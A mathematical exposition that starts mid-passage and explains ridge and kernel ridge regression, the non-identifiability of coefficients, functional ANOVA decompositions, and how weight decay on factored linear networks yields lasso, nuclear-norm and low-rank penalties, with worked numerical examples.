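where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every $X$, because any nonzero vector $v$ satisfies

$$v^\top(X^\top X + \lambda I)v = \|Xv\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2 > 0.$$

The same matrix is the second derivative of the objective, so the objective curves upward in every direction. It is therefore strictly convex and has at most one minimizer. Uniqueness requires a condition on the columns for the lasso, but only $\lambda > 0$ for ridge.

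In the example of two identical columns with $x^\top y = 3$, every entry of $X^\top X$ is 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the ridge equations are $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 3$ and $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 3$, so ridge returns $(1, 1)$ whether the true pair is $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ or $(100, -97)$. Every nonnegative pair with sum 2 was a lasso solution. Ridge gives only the equal split because its penalty is smaller there, with $1^2 + 1^2$ less than $2^2 + 0^2$, for example. The coefficients are equal because of the penalty, so they are not evidence that the inputs matter equally.

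Near-copies get almost the same treatment, even though their coefficients are identifiable. Suppose the two columns have length 1 and inner product 0.99, the true coefficients are $(3, 0)$, and there is no noise:

| $\lambda$ | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1.01, 0.98) |
| 0.01 | (2.24, 0.74) |
| 0.0001 | (2.99, 0.01) |

Ridge multiplies the sum of the coefficients by $1.99/(1.99+\lambda)$ and their difference by $0.01/(0.01+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ it keeps two thirds of the sum but only 1% of the difference. In general, ridge multiplies the component of the coefficient vector along each singular direction of $X$ by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the singular value, so it shrinks most in the directions where the inputs vary least. Noise also affects the estimates most in those directions. Without a penalty, the standard error along the difference direction here would be ten times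 the noise level, so an analyst with noisy data usually can't recover $(3, 0)$ just by choosing a tiny $\lambda$.

### What ridge estimates when inputs outnumber observations

Multiplying out both sides confirms that $(X^\top X + \lambda I)X^\top = X^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)$. The ridge estimate therefore also equals

$$\hat\beta = X^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

The ridge estimate is $X^\top$ times a vector, so it is a weighted sum of the rows of $X$. It always lies in the row space, the set of all such sums, whether or not the true $\beta$ does. Shao and Deng conclude that with fixed inputs and $p > n$, ridge estimates $\theta$, the projection of $\beta$ onto the row space. This projection satisfies $X\theta = X\beta$.

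The two vectors can look very different. Take two observations of three inputs, with one true effect and no noise:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = (3, 0, 0), \qquad y = (3, 0).$$

Adding any multiple of $(1, 1, -1)$ to $\beta$ leaves $X\beta$ unchanged. Removing the part of $\beta$ in that direction gives the projection

$$\theta = (3, 0, 0) - (1, 1, -1) = (2, -1, 1).$$

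Ridge returns $(1.13, -0.38, 0.75)$ at $\lambda = 1$ and approaches $(2, -1, 1)$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. It gives nonzero coefficients, one of them negative, to the two inputs that have no effect. The lasso at $\lambda = 1$ returns $(2, 0, 0)$, which has the right support. But the data would have been the same if the true coefficients had been $(2, -1, 1)$, and the lasso would then have been wrong about two of the three inputs.

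The data here determine $\beta_1 + \beta_3 = 3$ and $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = 0$, along with any linear combination of these sums. Both $\beta$ and $\theta$ satisfy these equations, but they can give different predictions for a new observation outside the row space. At $(1, 0, 0)$, for example, $\beta$ predicts 3 and $\theta$ predicts 2.

Shao and Deng point out that a $\beta$ with many zeros can have a projection $\theta$ with none. But a projection cannot be longer than the original vector, so if $\beta$ is short and there are very many inputs, most entries of $\theta$ must be small. They therefore propose setting the small entries of the ridge estimate to zero. They prove that, under conditions on $X$ and $\theta$, this keeps the large entries of $\theta$ and drops the small ones with probability approaching 1. The selected inputs describe $\theta$, so they need not match the support of $\beta$.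 Shao and Deng accept this because they think it inappropriate to judge inputs by a $\beta$ that cannot be distinguished from others using the data.

Bühlmann wants p-values for the entries of $\beta$ itself, so he has to correct for the projection. In the example,

$$\theta_2 = -\tfrac13\beta_1 + \tfrac23\beta_2 + \tfrac13\beta_3,$$

and the true effect of the first input alone makes $\theta_2$ equal to $-1$. His correction estimates what the other inputs contribute, for instance with the lasso, and subtracts it. With the lasso estimate $(2, 0, 0)$, the contribution is $-0.67$, which leaves $-0.33$ instead of $-1$. The p-values then include an allowance for the remaining error. The correction is only as good as the initial estimate, so it brings back the assumption that $\beta$ is sparse.

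Random inputs can make the population's $\beta$ identifiable when $p > n$, but the ridge estimate still lies in the row space of the sample. If the inputs are independent normal variables with equal variance, that space is a random $n$-dimensional subspace, and projecting $\beta$ onto it shrinks each coefficient, on average, to $n/p$ of its true value. With 100 observations of 1,000 inputs, the average is a tenth of the true value before any shrinkage from $\lambda$.

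### No preferred axes

A rotation $R$ of the coordinates leaves the ridge penalty unchanged. Suppose an analyst rotates the inputs, replacing $X$ with $XR^\top$. Since $R^\top R = I$, the ridge estimate becomes

$$(RX^\top X R^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}RX^\top y = R\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The coefficients rotate along with the inputs, and the predictions stay the same.

For example, suppose two orthogonal columns of length 1 have true coefficients $(3, 0)$, with no noise and $\lambda = 1$. Ridge returns $(1.5, 0)$. If the analyst replaces the inputs by their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, ridge returns $(1.06, 1.06)$, which is still $(1.5, 0)$ in the original coordinates. The lasso returns $(2, 0)$ with the original inputs, but with the new ones it returns $(1.12, 1.12)$, which is $(1.59, 0)$ in the original coordinates. The lasso's predictions therefore depend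 on the choice of axes.

The L2 penalty thus does not favor vectors that use few inputs. A ridge estimate has an exact zero only when the data happen to produce one, as the orthogonal columns do here, and rotating the inputs can remove it.

Ridge coefficients depend on the predictors' units, even though ridge is invariant to rotation. In Shalizi's regression with weight in pounds and mass in kilograms, suppose the total effect is $c$ per kilogram. For small $\lambda$, ridge gives a coefficient of about $0.38c$ to pounds and $0.17c$ to kilograms, so the pound column accounts for 83% of the effect. If the analyst records mass in grams instead, the pound column accounts for almost none of it. Dividing the columns by their standard deviations makes them identical again, so ridge splits the effect evenly.

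### From coefficients to functions

The second formula for the ridge estimate gives the prediction for a new input $x$ as

$$x^\top\hat\beta = x^\top X^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

The inputs enter the formula only through inner products, either between two training examples or between a training example and the new input. Rotations preserve inner products, which explains the invariance. The same formula also fits a nonlinear function if we replace the inner product with another measure of similarity.

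A *kernel* is a symmetric function $k(x, x')$ for which

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0$$

for all points $x_i$ and numbers $c_i$. Ordinary inner products satisfy this, because the sum is then the squared length of $\sum_i c_i x_i$. Another example is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to zero for distant ones.

Each kernel defines a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), which is a space of functions with an inner product. For every input $x$, the space contains the function $k(\cdot, x)$, which measures similarity to $x$. The inner product satisfies the *reproducing property*

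$$f(x) = \langle f,\, k(\cdot, x)\rangle.$$

In a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), evaluating a function at $x$ means taking its inner product with $k(\cdot, x)$. A weighted sum $f = \sum_i a_i k(\cdot, x_i)$ therefore has squared norm $\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j)$. The RKHS contains all such sums and their limits. With $k(x, x') = x^\top x'$, it contains the linear functions $f(x) = \beta^\top x$, and the norm of $f$ is the L2 norm of $\beta$. The squared RKHS norm therefore extends the ridge penalty to other kernels. With the Gaussian kernel, it penalizes functions that change abruptly.

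*Kernel ridge regression* minimizes

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - f(x_i))^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2$$

over all functions in the RKHS. This space can have infinitely many dimensions, but the solution needs only $n$ numbers. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a short proof of this *representer theorem*. Write any candidate as $f = g + h$, where $g$ is a weighted sum of the functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$ at the training inputs and $h$ is orthogonal to all of them. Then

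$$f(x_i) = \langle g + h,\, k(\cdot, x_i)\rangle = g(x_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \|h\|^2.$$

Dropping $h$ leaves every training prediction unchanged and reduces the penalty unless $h$ is already zero. The minimizer therefore has the form

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i).$$

Let $K$ be the matrix with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$. The training predictions are $K\alpha$ and the squared norm is $\alpha^\top K\alpha$, so the objective becomes $\tfrac12\|y - K\alpha\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\alpha^\top K\alpha$. Its gradient is zero when

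$$K\big[(K + \lambda I)\alpha - y\big] = 0,$$

which $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$ solves. Kanagawa and colleagues have $n\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$ because they average the squared errors instead of adding them.

### How much of the function the data determine

The part $h$ that the proof discards is the kernel counterpart of the part of $\beta$ outside the row space. Amini (2019), in *Spectrally-truncated kernel ridge regression and its free lunch*, notes that when the training inputs are fixed, two functions that agree at all of them give the responses the same distribution. Only the true function's projection onto the span of the functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$ is therefore identifiable. Among all functions that match the true function at the training inputs, this projection has the smallest norm.

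The kernel determines the shape of the fitted function where there are no data. Suppose the only training example has input 0 and response 3. With the Gaussian kernel and $\lambda = 1$, the fitted function is $1.5\exp(-x^2)$, a bump that falls to zero away from the example. The data contain no evidence for the bump's shape or for predictions of zero far away.

A limit on the norm of the true function makes this ambiguity measurable. Without noise, the fit that interpolates the data is the projection of the true function. By the reproducing property, its error at $x$ is at most the norm of the true function times the distance from $k(\cdot, x)$ to the span of the training functions. For one training example at 0, that distance is

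$$\sqrt{1 - \exp(-2x^2)},$$

which is 0.14 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.93 at $x = 1$. So if the true function has norm 1, the data determine its value at 0.1 to within 0.14. At 1 they determine almost nothing, because a function of norm 1 can't exceed 1 anywhere. Kanagawa and colleagues show that this distance is also the posterior standard deviation in Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that treats the unknown function as random.

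### A unique function with weights that may not be unique

The objective is strictly convex in $f$, so the fitted function is unique for every $\lambda > 0$. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*, remark that the weights $\alpha$ need not be unique unless $K$ is invertible. Repeating a training input, for example, makes $K$ singular.

Let two training examples have the same input $x$, with $k(x, x) = 1$, and responses 2 and 4. Then

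$$\hat f = \alpha_1 k(\cdot, x) + \alpha_2 k(\cdot, x) = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,k(\cdot, x),$$

so only the sum of the weights matters. At $\lambda = 1$, the best sum is 2. The formula $(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$ returns $\alpha = (0, 2)$, but $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(100, -98)$ give exactly the same function and minimize the objective equally well.

This resembles the example with identical columns, except that two rows of the data are now identical. In that example the penalty broke the tie, because $(3, 0)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$ have different L2 norms. Here it doesn't, because the penalty $\alpha^\top K\alpha = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)^2$ depends only on the function, which is the same for all the tied weights.

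Ordinary ridge regression is kernel ridge regression with a linear kernel, where $K = XX^\top$ and $\hat\beta = X^\top\alpha$. With more observations than inputs, $K$ is always singular, so $\alpha$ is not unique even when $\beta$ is identifiable. With more inputs than observations, $\alpha$ is usually unique, but $\beta$ is not identifiable.

The weights also answer a different question from regression coefficients. There is one $\alpha_i$ for each training example, not for each input feature. Rearranging $(K + \lambda I)\alpha = y$ gives

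$$\alpha_i = \frac{y_i - \hat f(x_i)}{\lambda}.$$

The formula thus gives each example a weight equal to the model's error on it divided by $\lambda$. In the example with the repeated input, the prediction is 2, so the errors are 0 and 2, matching the weights $(0, 2)$. A large $\alpha_i$ can mean that example $i$ is an outlier, but it doesn't identify which of that example's features matter. In a model of patients, the weights would belong to patients rather than to features such as blood pressure or age.

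With the linear kernel, multiplying these weights, $\alpha$, by $X^\top$ gives coefficients on the inputs. Other kernels correspond to linear models on transformed inputs. With two input variables, the kernel $(1 + x^\top x')^2$ corresponds to a constant, both inputs, their squares and their product, each suitably scaled, and one could report coefficients on those. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many transformed inputs, so a list of coefficients would be of little use. The same is true of some ReLU networks that learn many tasks at once, because their solutions match those of a kernel method.

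### Splitting a function into effects

One way back to the features is to write the fitted function as a sum of parts that each involve only a few inputs:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<l} f_{jl}(x_j, x_l) + \cdots$$

The functions $f_j$ are main effects and the functions $f_{jl}$ are pairwise interactions. This is a *functional ANOVA* decomposition, which generalizes analysis of variance. A main effect is a curve instead of a single number, but one can still ask whether it rises or falls.

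Without further constraints, even that question has no answer. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give the example

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2).$$

The main effect of $x_1$ rises on the left and falls on the right, but both sides are the same function. More data cannot show which main effect is correct, just as data cannot distinguish the factors $(2, 3)$ from $(20, 0.3)$ when the model uses only their product.

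The usual remedy requires each component to average to zero over each of its inputs, with the others held at any fixed values. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero, the interaction $x_1x_2$ meets this constraint, but $x_1(x_2 + 2)$ does not, because it averages to $2x_1$ over $x_2$. Moving that $2x_1$ into the main effect rewrites $-x_1 + x_1(x_2 + 2)$ as $x_1 + x_1x_2$.

Now suppose $x_2$ has mean $-2$. The interaction that averages to zero is then $x_1(x_2 + 2)$, not $x_1x_2$, so the main effect of $x_1$ is $-x_1$. In general, the slope of the main effect is 1 plus the mean of $x_2$. The constraint makes the components unique only relative to a distribution of inputs, so the same model can have a rising main effect in one population and a falling one in another. This is reasonable if the main effect means an average effect across a population, but the function alone doesn't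 determine it.

When inputs are correlated, the modeler must also choose whether the split into components accounts for that correlation. Park and colleagues fit a neural network whose parts each use few inputs, then split it into components by averaging over each input separately, as if the inputs were independent. In *The SKIM-FA Kernel*, Agrawal and Broderick (2021) instead use the joint distribution of the inputs. They require each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs, so that it contains only variation that simpler effects cannot explain.

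The results can differ even for $f = x_1x_2$. Let both inputs be normal with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Averaging over each input separately leaves $x_1x_2$ as a pure interaction. Under the joint distribution, large values of $x_1$ tend to occur with large values of $x_2$ of the same sign, so each input alone predicts some of the product, and the decomposition includes the main effects $0.4(x_1^2 - 1)$ and $0.4(x_2^2 - 1)$.

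Neither constraint helps when two inputs are identical. The functions $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ agree wherever $x_1 = x_2$, so the effect cannot be assigned to one input from the joint distribution. The uniqueness theorem that Agrawal and Broderick use excludes this case by requiring the inputs to have a joint density. Averaging as if the inputs were independent gives $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ different components, but it does so by evaluating them at points with $x_1 \neq x_2$, where there are no data to check which function is right.

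*ANOVA kernels* build the decomposition into a kernel model. For two inputs, with a kernel $k_j$ for each, the ANOVA kernel is

$$(1 + k_1)(1 + k_2) = 1 + k_1 + k_2 + k_1k_2.$$

The fitted function $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$ then splits into a constant, a function of each feature and a function of both. Each weight $\alpha_i$ still corresponds to a training example, but together the weights define a curve for each feature.

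Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues point out in *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis* (2011) that these parts usually aren't the functional ANOVA components, because they don't average to zero. Part of a main effect can end up in the interaction, as in $x_1(x_2 + 2)$. Their solution is to replace each one-input kernel by

$$k_0(x, x') = k(x, x') - \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[k(x, s)]\;\mathbb{E}_s[k(x', s)]}{\mathbb{E}_{s,t}[k(s, t)]},$$

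where $s$ and $t$ are independent draws of that input. Every function in the RKHS of $k_0$ averages to zero. For example, if $k(x, x') = 1 + xx'$ and the input has mean $m$, then

$$k_0(x, x') = \frac{(x - m)(x' - m)}{1 + m^2},$$

so in this case the replacement amounts to centering the input. The parts of the fitted function are then exactly its ANOVA components, assuming the inputs are independent. Durrande and colleagues use them to calculate what share of the function's variance comes from each input or combination of inputs. Changing the kernel also changes the penalty, however, so the new model generally makes different predictions from the one with the ordinary ANOVA kernel.

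### Rewriting a kernel fit as a linear model

Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, try to recover ordinary coefficients, one per input. If the $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as observations, every list of $n$ numbers equals $X\gamma$ for some $\gamma$. A kernel model's training predictions $\hat\eta$ are such a list, so a linear combination of the original inputs can reproduce them exactly.

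This is a weaker result than it may sound, since the same argument applies to $n$ random numbers. Moreover, when inputs outnumber observations, infinitely many vectors $\gamma$ reproduce the predictions. Simplifying the formula that Groenen and Greenacre use shows that their method selects

$$\gamma = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\hat\eta,$$

the shortest such vector. It lies in the row space, like a ridge estimate, and has the same drawback. In the example with true coefficients $(3, 0, 0)$, even a kernel model that fits both responses perfectly would get the coefficients $(2, -1, 1)$.

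The exact match also holds only for the training data. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and response 3. At $\lambda = 1$, a Gaussian kernel model predicts 1.5 for this example, and so does the linear function $1.5x$. But at $x = 3$ the kernel model predicts 0.03, while the linear function gives 4.5. Groenen and Greenacre note that predictions for new data can differ even when the training predictions match.

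One test of the method used 179 apples, predicting their dissolved solids content from 255 measurements of the light spectrum. Each of 100 random splits used 119 apples for training and the other 60 for testing. The kernel model and its linear version had identical training errors, as the algebra requires. On the test apples, the kernel model was more accurate in about 62 of the 100 splits, so the linear version's disadvantage was modest here.

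With fewer inputs than observations, a linear combination usually can't reproduce the training predictions. The method then approximates the kernel matrix $K$ by one that a linear model can produce, and reports the share of the squared entries of $K$ that the approximation retains. For 975 people, 662 of whom had Crohn's disease, Groenen and Greenacre predicted the diagnosis from the abundance of 48 genera of gut bacteria. The approximation typically retained 75% of the kernel matrix. The median error rates over 100 random splits were:

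| Model | Training errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Linear approximation of the kernel | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The kernel model beat logistic regression by 4.3 percentage points on the test data. The approximation retained three quarters of the kernel matrix but only 0.6 points of that advantage. Its coefficients were mostly smaller versions of the logistic regression coefficients and varied less from split to split. They are therefore a more stable linear summary of which bacteria are associated with the disease, but they do not explain the nonlinear predictions that made the kernel model more accurate.

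## What penalty does weight decay on the factors place on their product?

Ridge regression penalizes the coefficients, and kernel regression penalizes the fitted function. Weight decay in a deep network penalizes the squared entries of each weight matrix, although the predictions depend only on what the matrices compute together. For linear networks, we can derive the exact penalty this places on the end-to-end map, which is the product of all the factors. If each coefficient is a product of two scalars, weight decay on the scalars is a lasso penalty on the coefficients. If the factors are full matrices, weight decay penalizes the singular values of their product and favors low rank.

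### Representation cost

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model, $f_\theta$ the function they compute, and $C(\theta)$ the penalty on them. The *representation cost* of a function $f$ is the smallest penalty with which the model can compute it:

$$R(f) = \min_{\theta:\ f_\theta = f} C(\theta).$$

For example, suppose one coefficient is stored as $w = uv$ with penalty $\tfrac12(u^2 + v^2)$. The pairs $(2, 3)$ and $(20, 0.3)$ both give $w = 6$, with penalties of 6.5 and about 200. The smallest penalty for $w = 6$ is its representation cost, which is 6 and is reached at $(\sqrt6, \sqrt6)$.

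Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, use this quantity to compare architectures. It tells us what a parameter penalty does, because minimizing over parameters is equivalent to minimizing over functions with $R$ as the penalty. To see this, first choose a function and then the cheapest parameters that compute it:

$$\min_\theta\big[\text{loss}(f_\theta) + \lambda C(\theta)\big] = \min_f\Big[\text{loss}(f) + \lambda \min_{\theta:\ f_\theta = f} C(\theta)\Big] = \min_f\big[\text{loss}(f) + \lambda R(f)\big].$$

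The loss moves outside the inner minimum because it is the same for all parameters that compute $f$. The argument holds for any type of loss and for both linear and nonlinear networks. Calculating $R$ is the hard part.

Ongie and Parhi (2026) show in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that kernel regression fits the same scheme. If a model computes $f(x) = w^\top\varphi(x)$ from transformed inputs $\varphi(x)$, the smallest $\|w\|^2$ that produces $f$ is the squared RKHS norm of $f$. Because the model is linear in its parameters, a squared penalty on them remains a squared penalty on the function, which is no longer the case when parameters are multiplied together.

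### Products of scalars

Start with a single coefficient $\beta = uv$. Since $(|u| - |v|)^2$ cannot be negative,

$$\tfrac12(u^2 + v^2) \ge |uv| = |\beta|,$$

with equality exactly when $|u| = |v|$. This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, applied to $u^2$ and $v^2$. Two factors of size $\sqrt{|\beta|}$ reach the bound, so the representation cost is $|\beta|$.

In an *elementwise factorization*, every coefficient has its own factors and nothing mixes the coordinates. The costs then add up to the L1 norm:

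$$\min_{u_jv_j = \beta_j}\ \tfrac12\big(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2\big) = \sum_j|\beta_j| = \|\beta\|_1.$$

Hoff (2017), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proved this equivalence and used it to compute lasso estimates with ridge regression. For a fixed $v$, the model is linear in $u$, with each input $j$ multiplied by $v_j$, so the best $u$ is a ridge estimate. The algorithm updates $u$ and $v$ in turn, each by ridge regression. On 100 simulated datasets with 150 observations and 100 inputs, its objective values matched those of two other lasso algorithms to within 0.001%. It needed a median of 16 rounds, or 32 ridge regressions.

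It may seem odd that a smooth penalty can produce exact zeros, since ridge regression normally doesn't. Take one input of length 1 with $x^\top y = z > 0$. Up to a constant, the objective is

$$\tfrac12(z - uv)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2 + v^2).$$

Moving from the origin to $u = v = t$ lowers the loss by about $zt^2$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda t^2$. Both changes are quadratic, so when $z \le \lambda$ the move doesn't reduce their sum, however small $t$ is. The lasso has the same threshold. Here the zeros arise because the product flattens the loss around the origin, not because the penalty has a kink. With $z = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best factors are $u = v = \sqrt2$, and their product is 2, which is also the lasso estimate.

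If the two factors have different weight decay, with penalty $au^2 + bv^2$, the same inequality gives a minimum penalty of $2\sqrt{ab}\,|uv|$ for a given product. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ therefore doesn't change the penalty on the product. Decaying only $u$, so that $b = 0$, puts no penalty on the product, because the model can shrink $u$ toward zero and grow $v$ to keep $uv$ fixed.

Because the two-stage argument holds for any loss, this also works inside nonlinear models. Ziyin and Wang (2023), in *spred*, prove that for any differentiable loss, including a neural network's, the local minima of the factorized problem correspond to those of the L1 problem. The factorization therefore adds no bad local minima of its own. Kolb, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Edges*, extend the equivalence to many other penalties. One of them is the group lasso, which results when a whole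 block of coefficients $\beta = uw$ shares one scalar factor $u$:

$$\tfrac12\big(u^2 + \|w\|^2\big) \ge |u|\,\|w\| = \|\beta\|_2.$$

Here $\|\beta\|_2$ is the unsquared L2 norm. It has a kink where the whole block is zero, so the penalty can set all of the block's coefficients to zero together.

With $L$ factors per coefficient, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means becomes

$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^L u_l^2 \ \ge\ \Big(\prod_{l=1}^L u_l^2\Big)^{1/L} = |\beta|^{2/L},$$

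with equality when all the factors have the same absolute value. The cost of a coefficient then depends on the number of factors as follows:

| Coefficient | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 4 | 1.52 |

With one factor, the penalty is close to zero for a tiny coefficient and high for a large one. With ten factors, a coefficient gets most of its penalty just from being nonzero. As the number of factors $L$ grows, the total penalty approaches the number of nonzero coefficients. Large coefficients also shrink less with more factors, because the penalty rises more slowly there. In the one-input example with $z = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 2 with two factors and 2.51 with three.

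The $1/L$ in front of the sum is a convention. Without it, as in the results of Dai and colleagues, the penalty is $L|\beta|^{2/L}$, so adding layers at a fixed weight decay coefficient changes both the shape of the penalty and its strength.

### Identical columns with three factors

In the regression with two identical columns and $x^\top y = 3$, the data determine only the sum of the coefficients. At $\lambda = 1$, ridge returns $(1, 1)$, while every nonnegative pair with sum 2 solves the lasso problem. Writing each coefficient as a product of two factors and applying weight decay to the factors gives the same set of pairs as the lasso.

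With three factors per coefficient and the penalty $\tfrac13\sum u^2$, the objective for the coefficients is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12(3 - \beta_1 - \beta_2)^2 + |\beta_1|^{2/3} + |\beta_2|^{2/3}.$$

Suppose the coefficients sum to $s > 0$. Putting everything on one input costs $s^{2/3}$, while an even split costs $2(s/2)^{2/3} \approx 1.26\,s^{2/3}$. Other nonnegative splits fall in between, and coefficients of opposite sign need a larger total size for the same sum. So one coefficient must be zero, and the other minimizes $\tfrac12(3 - s)^2 + s^{2/3}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

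$$s + \tfrac23 s^{-1/3} = 3, \qquad s \approx 2.51.$$

The two minimizers are therefore about $(2.51, 0)$ and $(0, 2.51)$. Each has an objective value of 1.97, compared with 2.44 for the best even split.

The penalty, not the data, leads the solution to use a single input here, just as ridge's penalty leads to an even split. The sparser solution is arguably more misleading because it looks like a finding about which input matters.

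### Products of two matrices

When the factors are full matrices, with $W = AB$, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2)$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The smallest penalty over all factorizations of $W$ is the nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$, the sum of its singular values.

The proof uses the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. If $W$ has rank $r$, then $\Sigma$ is an $r \times r$ diagonal matrix of the nonzero singular values, and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The trace of $\Sigma$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the nuclear norm. For any factorization $W = AB$,

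$$\|W\|_* = \mathrm{tr}(U^\top W V) = \mathrm{tr}\big((U^\top A)(BV)\big) \le \|U^\top A\|_F\,\|BV\|_F.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, since the trace of a product is an inner product of entries. Multiplying by $U^\top$ or $V$ as above cannot increase the Frobenius norm, so

$$\|U^\top A\|_F\,\|BV\|_F \le \|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F \le \tfrac12\big(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\big).$$

The last step is the scalar inequality from before. No factorization can therefore cost less than $\|W\|_*$. To reach this cost, give each factor the square root of every singular value:

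$$A = U\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad B = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top.$$

Each factor's squared Frobenius norm is then the sum of the singular values, so their average is $\|W\|_*$.

For the diagonal matrix $W$ with entries 4 and 1, the smallest penalty is 5, reached when both factors are diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Using $W$ as one factor and the identity as the other gives the same product but a penalty of $\tfrac12(17 + 2) = 9.5$.

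### Deeper products

With $L$ matrices, the cost is

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1 = W}\ \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. The right side is the *Schatten-$2/L$ quasi-norm* of $W$ raised to the power $2/L$. The Schatten-$p$ quasi-norm is $(\sum_i\sigma_i^p)^{1/p}$, written $\|W\|_{S_p}$.

The lower bound follows from a version of Hölder's inequality for singular values, which Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, identify as the key step:

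$$\|W_L\cdots W_1\|_{S_q} \le \prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_{S_{p_l}} \qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \frac1q = \sum_{l=1}^L\frac1{p_l}.$$

The Schatten-2 norm is the Frobenius norm, so set every $p_l$ to 2. Then $1/q = L/2$, which means $q = 2/L$. Raising both sides to the power $2/L$ and applying the inequality of means gives

$$\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L} \le \Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2\Big)^{1/L} \le \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2.$$

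Again there are factors that reach the bound. They divide each singular value equally among the layers:

$$W_1 = \Sigma^{1/L}V^\top, \qquad W_2 = \dots = W_{L-1} = \Sigma^{1/L}, \qquad W_L = U\Sigma^{1/L}.$$

In the balanced factorization of $W$, each factor has squared Frobenius norm $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$, and each singular value $\sigma_i$ of $W$ is a product of $L$ equal scalars, one from each layer, as in the elementwise case. Hölder's inequality shows that misaligned factors cannot have a smaller penalty. Every factorization that minimizes the penalty is balanced, but the hidden layers can still be rotated.

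For an $m \times n$ matrix $W$, Dai and colleagues assume that each hidden layer has at least $\min(m, n)$ units, so that the network can represent every matrix of that size. A narrower network can represent only matrices whose rank is no larger than its smallest width. The minimum penalty for those matrices is the same, because the factors that achieve it need only $r$ hidden units per layer. Extra width doesn't lower the minimum either, since the lower bound holds for factors of any size. Weight decay can therefore favor low rank even when the architecture doesn't limit the rank.

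Depth determines how strong this preference is. Compare a matrix with singular values 4 and 1 to a rank-1 matrix with the same nuclear norm:

| Singular values | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 17 | 5 | 3.52 | 2.32 | 2.03 |
| 5, 0 | 25 | 5 | 2.92 | 1.38 | 1.03 |

With one layer, the rank-1 matrix has the larger penalty. With two layers the penalties are equal, and with more layers the rank-1 matrix has the smaller penalty. As the depth grows, each nonzero singular value contributes about 1, so the penalty approaches the rank.

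The effect can be large when the data leave part of the matrix open. In *matrix completion*, the task is to fill in missing entries. Suppose three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are known:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&?\end{pmatrix}$$

If $\lambda$ is small enough, the network fits the known entries almost exactly and the penalty alone determines the missing one. The three entries worth comparing are:

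| Missing entry | Singular values | Cost with 1 layer | Cost with 2 layers | Cost with 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56, 1.56 | **9** | 4.12 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 10 | **4** | 3.08 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 25 | 5 | **2.92** |

Each bold entry is the minimum over all possible values of the missing entry, not just the three shown. The missing entry is filled in as 0 with one layer, 1 with two layers, and 4 with three. Only 4 gives a matrix of rank 1, so minimizing the nuclear norm favors low rank but doesn't always give the lowest rank that fits. If the true matrix has rank 1, the three-layer answer is right, but we can't tell from the three known entries whether its rank is 1.

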